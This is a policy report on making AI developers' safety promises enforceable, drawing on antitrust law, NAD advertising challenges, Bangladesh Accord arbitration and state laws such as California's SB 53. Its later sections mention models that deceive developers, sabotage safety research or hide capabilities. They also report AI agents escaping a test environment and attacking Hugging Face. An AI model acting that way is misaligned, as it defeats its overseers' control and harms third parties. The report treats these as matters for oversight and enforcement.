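Several legal changes could give developers more room to make safety agreements. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) starts with the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, under which courts judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover a pause. Felstead suggests doing so only for restrictions that are tied to a demonstrated risk, limited in time and subject to outside review. Another model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information about cyber threats. A similar exemption would suit the sharing of incident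 reports and cross-testing results, but would not protect a pause.

Regulators could also act without Congress. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, over the dissent of Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner. The two agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. In the meantime, developers can ask the Justice Department how it would view a particular plan. This "business review" is slow and commits nobody else, but it would let an official see a real agreement before it took effect.

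The case against any safe harbour is that companies would use it to hide ordinary collusion. A joint pause temporarily spares each company the expense of racing and keeps the leaders ahead. Shared standards can be written so that only very rich companies can meet them, which Ferguson calls a "moat". Competitors also learn one another's release dates at meetings about safety. Felstead, who favours legal protection, accepts much of this and opposes any general exemption for AI developers.

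The antitrust objection is stronger against some forms of cooperation than others. Sharing test results and accident reports doesn't restrict any company's output, and companies can remove prices and launch plans beforehand. A pause does restrict output, however the agreement is worded. An exemption for a pause would need an outsider to confirm that the danger was real, hear from smaller competitors and end the pause on time. The developers could pay for that work, but if they also chose the outsider, the public would have little reason to trust the findings.

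## Competitors' complaints in American advertising

Since 1971, American advertisers have taken complaints about one another to an outside body, the National Advertising Division (NAD). The industry founded it that year, in the face of calls for government regulation, to decide whether national advertisements are true and accurate. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit independent of the government, now runs it. NAD has permanent staff, written rules and thousands of published decisions, but it cannot fine a company or order an advertisement off the air, and a competitor may go to court instead.

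### How a challenge works

The current rules, BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), open the process to companies, organisations and consumers. In a standard case, the challenger files a letter of up to 20 pages with its evidence. The advertiser has 15 business days to answer, the challenger has 10 to reply, and the advertiser has 10 more for a final response. NAD may meet each side within the next 15 business days, and it decides within 20 after that. Without extensions, these steps add up to 70 business days, or 14 weeks, but BBB National Programs tells challengers that standard cases should take four to six months. A fast track for a single simple issue takes 20 business days.

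The advertiser must produce the evidence for its claim, so a challenger can start a case without knowing what tests the advertiser ran. An advertiser may keep trade secrets from the challenger, but it must show them to NAD and give the challenger a detailed summary of the methods and results. NAD ignores any evidence that a challenger will not share with the advertiser.

### A flea treatment for dogs

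A recent case concerned Merck Animal Health's Bravecto Quantum, an injection that protects dogs against fleas and ticks. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in July 2025 for 12 months of protection against several species of tick, but only 8 months against the lone star tick. Merck advertised "365 days of protection, all in one dose" and put the exception in small print. Elanco, a competitor, argued that the claims misled buyers, according to a lawyers' summary, Mondaq's *Ticked Off*. A standard challenge in 2025 cost a company of Elanco's size $29,600 or $37,000, depending on whether it belonged to BBB National Programs' partner scheme.

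NAD compared the advertisements with the FDA-approved label. In its decision of 5 March, reported in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Bravecto Quantum Safety Claim Supported* (2026), NAD accepted a claim that studies had shown the product to be a safe and effective way to protect dogs year-round. It recommended that Merck drop the boldest once-a-year claims or state the eight-month limit in the main text.

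Merck appealed part of the decision to the National Advertising Review Board. An advertiser may always appeal, for a fee of up to $33,750 in a standard case under the 2025 rules, while a challenger needs permission. Appeal panels normally have three members from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from the public. The panel agreed that the claims were misleading but found NAD's remedy too prescriptive. It would have accepted "up to" one year, with a clear notice nearby. Merck agreed to the notice but refused the words "up to", arguing that it would have to describe ticks differently from the way its competitors do. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Refers Merck Animal Health to FTC and FDA* (2026) reports that the board sent the case to the two agencies on 20 May.

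One of those agencies, the FDA (2026), had already written to Merck on 14 May that its 12-month claims were misleading and that selling the drug under them broke federal law. It had found the claims still on Merck's websites three days earlier, ten months after it approved the drug and two months after NAD's decision. The FDA also objected to a graph that showed average effectiveness above 90 percent up to day 301. It knew that one of the three studies behind the graph had failed to show adequate effectiveness consistently beyond two months, because it had reviewed the studies and discussed them with Merck in 2023. Elanco could find the misleading slogan without the privileged access to the evidence that the agency had had for years.

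### The record in 2025

BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, 10 percent more than in 2024.

| How the case ended | Competitors' challenges | Cases NAD opened itself | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD found every claim supported | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| NAD recommended changes to some claims | 19 | 7 | 28 |
| NAD recommended changing or dropping the claims | 41 | 17 | 58 |
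| NAD closed the case administratively | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Follow-up review without a referral | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Referral to a government agency | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| **Total** | **106** | **34** | **143** |

Public-interest groups brought the remaining three cases, and consumers brought none. NAD recommended at least one change in 60 of the 65 competitor challenges it decided on the merits. The review board heard eight appeals and upheld NAD in all of them.

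Only 8 percent of cases ended in a referral, but more than 8 percent of advertisers may have failed to comply, because a company can promise to change an advertisement and then change it too little. NAD completed 24 follow-up reviews in 2025, of which 23 arose from competitors' challenges and four ended in referral. Competitors therefore seem to do much of the checking both before and after a decision.

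The average time from opening a case to closing it fell by 20 percent, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). The law firm Kilpatrick wrote in *NAD 2024 Annual Report* that voluntary compliance also improved that year. Neither is a disinterested judge of the system, because BBB National Programs compiles these statistics about its own work and Kilpatrick regularly represents clients before NAD.

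### Why companies take part

A company that ignores NAD risks being referred to the FTC, which can take legal action against deceptive claims. BBB National Programs tells advertisers that the FTC gives these referrals priority, and that companies that refuse at first often return to the NAD process. GALA's *Inside NAD 2025* reports that Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said at NAD's September 2025 conference that the agency would continue to accept referrals. The voluntary process also keeps the FTC's workload manageable. The agency would struggle to investigate 143 disputes a year, but it can look at 12, each of which arrives with a file of evidence and arguments.

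Publicity and lost airtime also put pressure on advertisers. In March 2026 the supplement seller Iron Rock did not confirm that it would stop advertising "8,457MG" on capsules that held far less active ingredient. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Refers Iron Rock NAD+ Dietary Supplement Claims* (2026) announced that NAD would report the company to regulators and to the platforms that carried its advertisements. Each platform or television network decides for itself whether to drop an advertisement, so the sanction is not a joint boycott.

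A company can instead sue a competitor for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *CBBB Increase Fee for Filing NAD Challenges* (2010), judged a NAD challenge significantly cheaper. Partner companies then paid $3,500 to file. The largest now pay $40,320, which is still far less than the millions a federal case can cost. The advertiser also benefits, because a NAD decision is not a finding that it broke the law, and the parties agree not to subpoena NAD's files for later litigation.

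### Who can afford to complain

Filing fees rise with revenue. Since January 2026, according to BBB National Programs, a standard challenge by a company outside the partner scheme has cost $10,500 if its revenue is below $250 million and $50,400 if its revenue is above $5 billion. The lower fee is 0.2 percent of annual sales for a company with revenue of $5 million, while the higher fee is 0.0001 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Small companies pay more, $15,750, to use the fast track, and the appeal fee is the same for companies of all sizes. NAD can waive fees for hardship, but it does not pay for lawyers, laboratory tests or consumer surveys.

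A small challenger can get a hearing and still find it hard to win. In 2025, NAD decided four challenges that the oral-care company GuruNanda had brought against Procter & Gamble, and found every claim supported in three of them. These were three of the five competitor cases that year in which the advertiser won outright. Procter & Gamble may simply have had good evidence, so the results don't prove bias, but a company that can afford better studies has an advantage in any system that decides cases on studies.

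Industry money creates pressure to favour challengers as well as advertisers. Challengers' fees have helped pay for NAD since 2001, which gives it a reason to keep challengers satisfied. Their high success rate is consistent with that, but also with companies paying to bring only strong cases. The appeal structure favours advertisers, because their three representatives can decide a case by themselves. The rules exclude advertiser members whose employers compete directly with the advertiser in the case, but many of the others will work for companies that could be challenged next year. The 2025 appeals show no sign of leniency, but there were only eight.

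### Complaints as a competitive weapon

Even a complaint that fails can hurt a competitor, which has to pay lawyers, assemble its evidence within three weeks and perhaps pause a campaign. NAD's rules limit the tactical use of complaints. A law firm cannot file without naming its client, and NAD may drop a case if a party publicises it. An advertiser that wants to make accusations in response to a complaint has to file a separate challenge.

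ZenBusiness and Tailor Brands, which both help people set up companies, filed separate challenges against each other, and NAD recommended changes to the advertising of both. An advertiser that answers a complaint with another complaint may get a second misleading claim corrected, whereas an AI developer that skips a test because a competitor skipped one leaves a second test undone.

The public gains less when rivals settle. The rules let the two sides agree to end a case before NAD gives the advertiser its decision, although NAD may then open its own case. Competitors also have little reason to complain about a practice they all share. NAD itself opened the 2025 cases on how Apple, Microsoft and Samsung advertised AI features. It opens about a fifth of its cases on its own initiative, partly to review novel claims and claims that consumers cannot check.

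### AT&T's lawsuit

The rules forbid companies from using NAD's findings in their own promotion. On 23 October 2025, the telephone company AT&T launched a commercial that called its competitor T-Mobile the "most challenged for deceptive ads". AT&T said in an accompanying press release that NAD had asked T-Mobile 16 times in four years to correct its claims. The next day, NAD demanded that AT&T withdraw both the commercial and the press release, and BBB National Programs (2025) publicly accused the company of breaking the rules. Several television networks paused the commercial.

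AT&T sued BBB National Programs in a federal court in Texas on 30 October. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), AT&T argues that it never signed a contract to follow the rules, that the rules covered at most the cases in which it had taken part, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected a true statement. It also criticizes NAD as slow and reluctant to refer offenders, and says this let T-Mobile keep running misleading advertisements for months.

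AT&T's list of the 16 decisions partly supports that criticism. NAD objected to T-Mobile's "Price Lock" promise in 2022 and again, for a different service, in 2024. Four follow-up reviews of T-Mobile in 2025 ended without a referral. But the total of 16 is a poor measure of dishonesty, because it depends on how often competitors complain. Verizon and Charter each challenged the same claim of savings of up to 50 percent, and Comcast and Charter each challenged the same slogan about speed, so two claims account for four of the decisions. T-Mobile told MediaPost, in *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile*, that AT&T had filed most of the complaints.

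AT&T's lawsuit soon damaged the NAD process it criticised. T-Mobile refused to take part in a new case that AT&T had brought over its 5G network, citing concerns about confidentiality now that AT&T denied being bound by the rules. NAD referred T-Mobile to the FTC and state attorneys general, as BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) announced on 10 December. Eight days later, NAD retracted its demand and accepted that the commercial complied with its rules. AT&T dropped the suit the next day.

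No court decided whether the rules bind a company that has merely taken part in past cases. T-Mobile's explanation, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025), was that AT&T had threatened to overwhelm a small nonprofit with expensive litigation. T-Mobile had its own reasons to say so, and AT&T's legal arguments were not weak. Still, a reviewer that depends on goodwill is vulnerable to any participant with a large legal budget, and frontier developers have very large ones. Having each developer sign a binding contract before any dispute arose would at least remove AT&T's first argument.

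### Applying the model to AI developers

Elanco based its case on a public website and a public label. Rivals could police a developer's publication deadlines in much the same way, but they may never learn that the developer skipped a test.

NAD's rules of evidence would narrow that gap. If a developer stated publicly that it had tested whether a model would help with biological weapons before releasing it, a competitor would only have to challenge the statement, and the developer would have to produce its records. The reviewer could read them in full, while the competitor would see a summary. However, these rules would cover only what developers choose to claim, and a developer that feared a challenge might publish less or make vaguer claims.

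NAD might accept such a complaint today if the statement appeared in product marketing, since it treats promotional claims on a company's own website as advertising. It opened its first inquiries involving AI in 2024, and in a 2025 case it found that a study of whether users felt more productive did not support an objective claim about productivity. Judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon would require much more expertise. NAD's rules require it to close cases that are too technical for it to analyse meaningfully, so a body for AI safety would need its own specialists.

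Delay is the bigger problem. Merck can take a slogan off its website, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. For such a release, a decision after four to six months, or even 20 business days, would come too late unless the reviewer could delay the release until then.

That power would make complaints far more useful for harming competitors. If a six-week delay cost a developer $60 million, a competitor would gladly pay NAD's highest standard fee of $50,400 to cause one. NAD takes two business days to decide whether a complaint suits its fast track, and an AI body could use a similar period to reject weak complaints before they caused any delay. It would also need the power to award damages, which NAD lacks, so that it could make a company that complained in bad faith pay for the delay.

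## Binding arbitration under the Bangladesh factory safety accord

Clothing brands that buy from Bangladesh have signed a contract, whereas AT&T could argue that NAD's rules did not bind it because it had never signed one. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Three weeks later two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, concluded a five-year safety agreement with international brands. More than 200 companies from over 20 countries eventually joined, according to *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020).

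Campaigners had been offering brands a similar agreement since 2011. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the groups involved, Gap helped write it but decided in October 2012 to rely on its own factory monitoring instead. Only two companies, PVH and Tchibo, had signed before the Rana Plaza collapse.

### How the agreement works

Most brands do not own the factories that make their clothes, so the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) works through their purchasing. Each brand must require its suppliers to accept inspections and make necessary repairs by fixed dates. If a supplier refuses, the brand must warn it and ultimately stop buying from it. The brand must also agree prices that let the factory afford the repairs, or help in another way, such as with a loan. Brands fund the programme in proportion to how much they buy from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year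 each.

A Safety Inspector, who must not work for any brand, union or factory, directs the inspections. The inspector sends each report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and publishes it within six. Workers can complain to the inspector in confidence. A brand's own inspections count if the inspector considers them good enough, but the inspector's staff must still visit every factory at least once.

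A steering committee hires and pays the inspector. The unions and the brands each have up to three seats on it, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, provides a neutral chair. The committee may not interfere with the inspector's schedule or reports unless there is clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

The committee also hears disputes first, and has 21 days to decide by majority vote when one signatory accuses another of a breach. Either side may then appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the losing party's home country can enforce the award. The New York Convention, a treaty that obliges courts in most countries to enforce foreign arbitration awards, applies where relevant.

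### Two cases in The Hague

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI accused two brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time, and of failing to agree prices that would cover the work. The unions asked for a declaration of breach, money for repairs held in escrow by a neutral third party, and hazard pay for workers. Both brands strongly denied the accusations.

The steering committee could not decide either case. Each time, one brand representative and one union representative investigated and reported back. In the second case, according to the tribunal's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), the three brand representatives found no merit in the charge, the three union representatives disagreed, and the ILO chair did not break the tie. Equal votes kept either side from controlling the committee but left it unable to decide contested cases.

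The unions began arbitration against the first brand on 8 July 2016 and against the second on 11 October. The contract did not specify where the arbitration would take place, which institution would administer it, which country's law applied, or who would choose the presiding arbitrator if the parties could not agree. Levine, who served as the tribunal's secretary, reports with Ambast that the parties could not agree.

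The brands agreed to fill most of these gaps, though they could have exploited them. Both sides accepted a standard set of United Nations arbitration rules and chose The Hague as the legal seat. They asked the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation that administers tribunals for individual disputes, to run the cases, and asked its secretary-general to complete the panel. The same three arbitrators heard both cases and took office on 3 February 2017, almost seven months after the first filing.

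The brands then argued that the tribunal could not hear the claims. The contract allowed an appeal against a decision of the steering committee, and they said a deadlocked committee had not made one. If the tribunal had agreed, the three brand representatives could have blocked any case by voting together. On 4 September 2017, fourteen months into the unions' effort to get their first case heard, the tribunal ruled that the claims could proceed. It reasoned that the contract prescribed no particular form for a decision, and that a limit of 21 days hardly suggested a long written judgment. The committee had also investigated the charges, discussed them and told the parties the outcome.

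In the same order, the tribunal allowed its orders to be published with the brands' names removed. The brands had wanted to keep even the existence of the cases secret, while the unions had wanted to publish the names and the pleadings. The tribunal recognised a genuine public interest in the cases because the agreement covered more than 1,600 factories and 2 million workers. But the agreement also required information about which brand bought from which factory to be kept confidential.

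That ruling weakened the sanction. In the model of the merchants' court, a cheater suffers because the next trader can look up the cheater's name, but shoppers and investors still cannot tell which two of more than 200 signatories the unions accused. The brands had warned that disclosure would irreparably damage their reputations, which suggests that publicity could have added considerable pressure. However, publishing the names at that stage would have punished two companies before anyone had found them at fault.

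The tribunal had planned a hearing for March 2018, but both brands settled first. News of the first settlement came on 15 December 2017, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). The amount remains undisclosed. The second brand settled on 17 January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their last written arguments, according to the unions' lawyers, Covington (2018). It agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for supporting workers, according to IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018). The repair money came to at most about $13,000 per factory. The tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018, after the brands met the settlement terms.

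Filing a case had some effect even before the settlements. One factory supplying the second brand had completed 56 percent of its repairs in October 2016 and more than 90 percent a year later, according to a news report reposted by CPD, a research institute in Dhaka. Other factories supplying the same brand remained far behind.

The unions won money and their lawyers worked for free, but they did not want to repeat the experience. Christy Hoffman, UNI's general secretary, called the process "simply too expensive and onerous" in a speech (UNI Global Union, 2024). According to Pantland's *How can we build an international labour court?* (2022), the unions used settlement money to develop simpler rules. The resulting *International Labour Arbitration and Conciliation Rules* of 2021 are meant for agreements between companies and unions, and encourage the parties to settle.

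### What changed in the factories

By October 2018 inspectors had identified more than 122,000 safety violations and confirmed repairs for about 90 percent of them, according to a Bangladeshi manufacturer writing in FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*. The RMG Sustainability Council, a Bangladeshi body, took over the inspections in June 2020. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives repair figures as of 30 June 2026, and the figures for reported repairs include verified ones.

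| Type of hazard | Findings | Repairs verified by inspectors | Repairs reported by factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, electrical and structural | 156,325 | 81% | 88% |
| Boilers | 23,871 | 13% | 73% |

The fall from 90 to 81 percent does not mean that factories have become more dangerous, because the later total includes hazards that inspectors found on return visits, and the council changed its method in January 2026. Routine follow-up visits for boilers began only in June 2025, which explains much of the gap in the second row. Still, the average conceals some serious delays. For some fire-safety items, inspectors had verified little more than half of the repairs. In August 2025, only 649 of 1,891 factories held the letter recognising that they had completed the repairs ordered at the first inspection, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report August 2025* (2025).

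These figures come from the inspectorate itself and measure repairs, not accidents or deaths. They also cannot show how many of the repairs the factories would have made without the agreement.

### Renewals and withdrawals

The brands and unions corrected most of the faults in the arbitration clause when they renewed the agreement in 2018. The new text specified Dutch law and arbitration in The Hague, administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration. Keeping the inspectors in Bangladesh was harder. The inspectors needed a deal with the factory owners' association, reported by Just Style, to continue working for a 281-day transition period. The council that succeeded them has factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions. The owners' cooperation may have been necessary, but their board seats give the companies under inspection a lasting say in how the inspectorate is run, which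 creates a risk of capture.

The agreement became the International Accord in 2021 and later expanded to Pakistan. In September 2026 it announced a record 300 signatories, which buy about $26 billion of goods a year from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan. The separate agreement covering Bangladesh expires on 31 December 2026, and the parties are preparing to negotiate its renewal, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026).

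Brands can leave when their commitment ends, and a tribunal can enforce only the promises a company has made, while they last. Hugo Boss and the Polish group LPP did not renew their membership of the Pakistan programme in 2026 (FashionUnited, *Hugo Boss and LPP urged to rejoin Pakistan Accord*, 2026). Campaigners protested outside a Hugo Boss shop in London.

### Why a temporary tribunal was enough

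The tribunal was the only ad hoc part of the system. The inspectorate existed before the dispute, continued after it, and produced much of the evidence. The unions could show that a repair was late by comparing the deadline in a factory's repair plan with the inspectors' latest report, so they did not have to enter the factory themselves and the arbitrators did not need expertise in structural engineering.

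The deadlines also gave the arbitrators a precise standard to apply. The duty to make repairs "financially feasible" would have been much harder to apply, because the arbitrators would have had to examine confidential prices and decide how much of a factory's shortage of money was the brand's fault. Because of the settlements, no tribunal has had to make that decision.

The unions were better placed to bring complaints than a brand's rivals would have been, because they do not sell clothes and gain no customers when a brand suffers. They also had a reason not to ask for too much, since garment workers could lose their jobs if a brand reacted by leaving Bangladesh. The unions still had interests of their own, such as the $300,000 for their fund.

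### Arbitrators and the side that appoints them

In both cases the unions appointed Hans Petter Graver, a Norwegian law professor, and the brands appointed Graham Dunning, an English barrister. Donald Francis Donovan presided. There is no sign in the published record that any of them was partial. But an arbitrator may favour the party that appointed them, and it is hard to tell from past votes whether this happens. A brand will choose someone who already tends to agree with brands, so a vote in its favour may reflect the arbitrator's existing views rather than loyalty.

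Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, used survey experiments to separate the two explanations. They gave arbitration professionals around the world a short description of an imaginary case. They randomly told some participants that a party had appointed them and others that the appointment was blind, so they did not know who had chosen them (Puig, *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2016). Because the groups were assigned at random, participants' earlier sympathies could not systematically explain a difference in their answers. Participants tended to favour the side that had appointed them.

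The effect could be smaller in real cases because arbitrators, unlike survey participants, have to defend their views to two colleagues and sign a reasoned award. It could also be larger, because arbitrators may hope for another well-paid appointment from the same client.

One remedy is to make real appointments blind as well. Each party still picks an arbitrator, but an institution keeps the arbitrators from learning who picked them. This should reduce the loyalty that Puig and Strezhnev measured, but a party could still choose someone who already shares its views. CPR, an American dispute-resolution institute, has offered a version of this. When Davis, a lawyer at the firm Aceris, wrote about it, he knew of no reported case that had used it. He expected difficulties with interviewing candidates and challenging appointments.

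In July 2023 a United Nations commission adopted a code of conduct for arbitrators in investment disputes, which reinforces their duties of independence and impartiality, as JD Supra's *Fix Up, Look Sharp* reports. *Systemic Bias and the Institution of International Arbitration* argues, however, that regulating individual arbitrators does not address biases that come from the culture of arbitration.

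The steering committee's regulations already contained a simpler way to choose an arbitrator. The committee would unanimously approve a panel of at least three arbitrators, and the parties to a dispute would eliminate names until one remained. Because neither side would have appointed that arbitrator, there would be no appointing side to favour. FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, also has parties strike names from lists, and some governments that arbitrate trade appeals draw arbitrators from a standing pool. However, the brands argued that the regulations conflicted with the contract, and each side appointed its own arbitrator.

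Supporters of party appointment answer that a losing party will accept a ruling more readily if it helped choose the arbitrators. If each side appoints one, the two arbitrators' leanings may also roughly cancel out. But people who are not parties to the case, such as the users of an AI model, don't get to appoint an arbitrator who leans their way.

### A contract for AI developers

A contract between AI developers and an outside organisation could copy much of this. The developers would pay for a permanent inspectorate in proportion to their revenue, but could not dismiss the inspector over an unwelcome report. A developer's own tests could count if the inspector approved the method and the inspector's staff also ran some tests. Employees could report problems to the inspector instead of to their employer.

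The duties would have to resemble repair deadlines. An arbitrator would find it hard to judge the White House accord's promise to maintain "robust internal controls", and much easier to judge a promise to close any gap in a model's safety filters within fourteen days of the inspector's notice. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Model Arbitration Clauses for the Resolution of Disputes Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* (2020) already provides wording for the rest of the procedure.

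An AI version of the Bangladesh procedure would need to be faster and offer a different remedy. A late factory repair can still save lives if it comes before a fire, but a developer could release several generations of models in the two years that the first case lasted. The contract would need an arbitrator on call who could order a short delay within days. The unions could ask for the cost of unfinished repairs, whereas an organisation that complained about a skipped test would struggle to prove any loss of its own. The contract should therefore fix the payment in advance, ideally to be drawn from money the developer had already deposited.

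Such a contract would also carry less antitrust risk than a joint pause, as long as each developer made promises only about its own models.

The unions' role would be harder to fill. The unions represented people in physical danger, had income independent of the brands, and could still bring a case years later. The people whom a dangerous AI model might harm have no comparable organisation. Developers' employees are well placed to notice a breach, but many own shares in the company. Large customers have money and lawyers but may prefer to get a new model early. An evaluator such as METR has the expertise but would be better suited to the role of inspector, and the same organisation should not both gather the evidence and bring the case.

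That leaves consumer groups, trade unions outside the AI industry and charities concerned with AI safety. It would be sensible to give several of them the right to complain, so that a developer could not avoid complaints by winning over just one. They would also need a legal fund that developers paid into but could not withhold, because few of these groups could count on free lawyers for every case.

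Developers would still have to agree to sign. Pantland, writing for IndustriALL, concedes that companies are reluctant to accept binding agreements because they see new liabilities and no benefit. Most of the clothing brands changed their minds only after the Rana Plaza collapse. To encourage AI developers to sign before a disaster, governments and other large buyers could make the contract a condition of purchase.

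## State laws that bind developers to their published promises

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to keep whatever safety promises they publish, even without a contract. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious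 crime that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but the company decides what to promise on each. If it promises annual tests, for example, it must run them every year. The state therefore avoids writing technical standards that would soon be out of date. But a precise promise exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one.

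A developer can also change its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification, so outsiders may learn of a weaker promise only after the company has begun to act on it.

A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about its compliance. The law exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exemption for breaking the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own promise could still owe a penalty.

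Only the state's attorney general, an elected official, may sue for these penalties, but SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact.

Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The earlier draft that Stanford Law School (2025) analysed also required independent audits. The enacted law requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require it to hire any.

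### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, but New York enforces them differently.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
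|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who enforces | The attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The figures for New York's fines come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

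New York's office is a permanent authority that can write detailed rules. It could, for example, require developers to define the terms in their frameworks. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers will each pay a proportionate share of the office's costs. A compulsory levy is safer than a voluntary fee because a company cannot withhold it after an unwelcome decision. Like any permanent enforcer, the office could be captured by the industry it oversees, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, the state attorney general can also enforce some of the duties.

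Illinois has done more to help detect breaches. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Auditors can look for breaches that no employee has reported and no outsider could see, but an auditor that depends on the developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

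### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first known complaint about a breach of SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

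The dispute concerned a clause on misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require these safeguards and that OpenAI had not put them in place. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI maintained the clause applied only where High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

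The Midas Project's reading would require an enforcer to show only the rating and the missing safeguards. OpenAI's reading would also require the enforcer to show that the model was autonomous. OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

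OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. They tend to interpret an unclear penal law in the accused's favour, which would help OpenAI. SB 53 does not settle which approach suits a promise that a company wrote and the state then made compulsory.

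If OpenAI's clarification materially changed the framework, the company had 30 days to publish the revised text and justify the change. If it only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had no such duty, but a court would have to find that meaning in the original words. The Midas Project sensibly argued that, in either case, OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

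### What the attorney general did next

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Bonta did act on a later incident. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safety experts again suspected that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, so Fortune (2026) returned to the February dispute. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, and he sued OpenAI on 16 November.

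The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to comply with its own internal policies. That resembles an SB 53 case, but the two claims rest on older laws, the law of public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The older laws may be more useful, since SB 53 provides only for a penalty when a developer breaks its framework.

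OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### One official's discretion

Under SB 53, The Midas Project could only publish its allegation and send it to the attorney general. It has no right to a decision, to reasons or to an appeal if the attorney general declines to act, and he has no deadline. By contrast, a company that complains to the National Advertising Division about a competitor's slogan gets a written answer within months.

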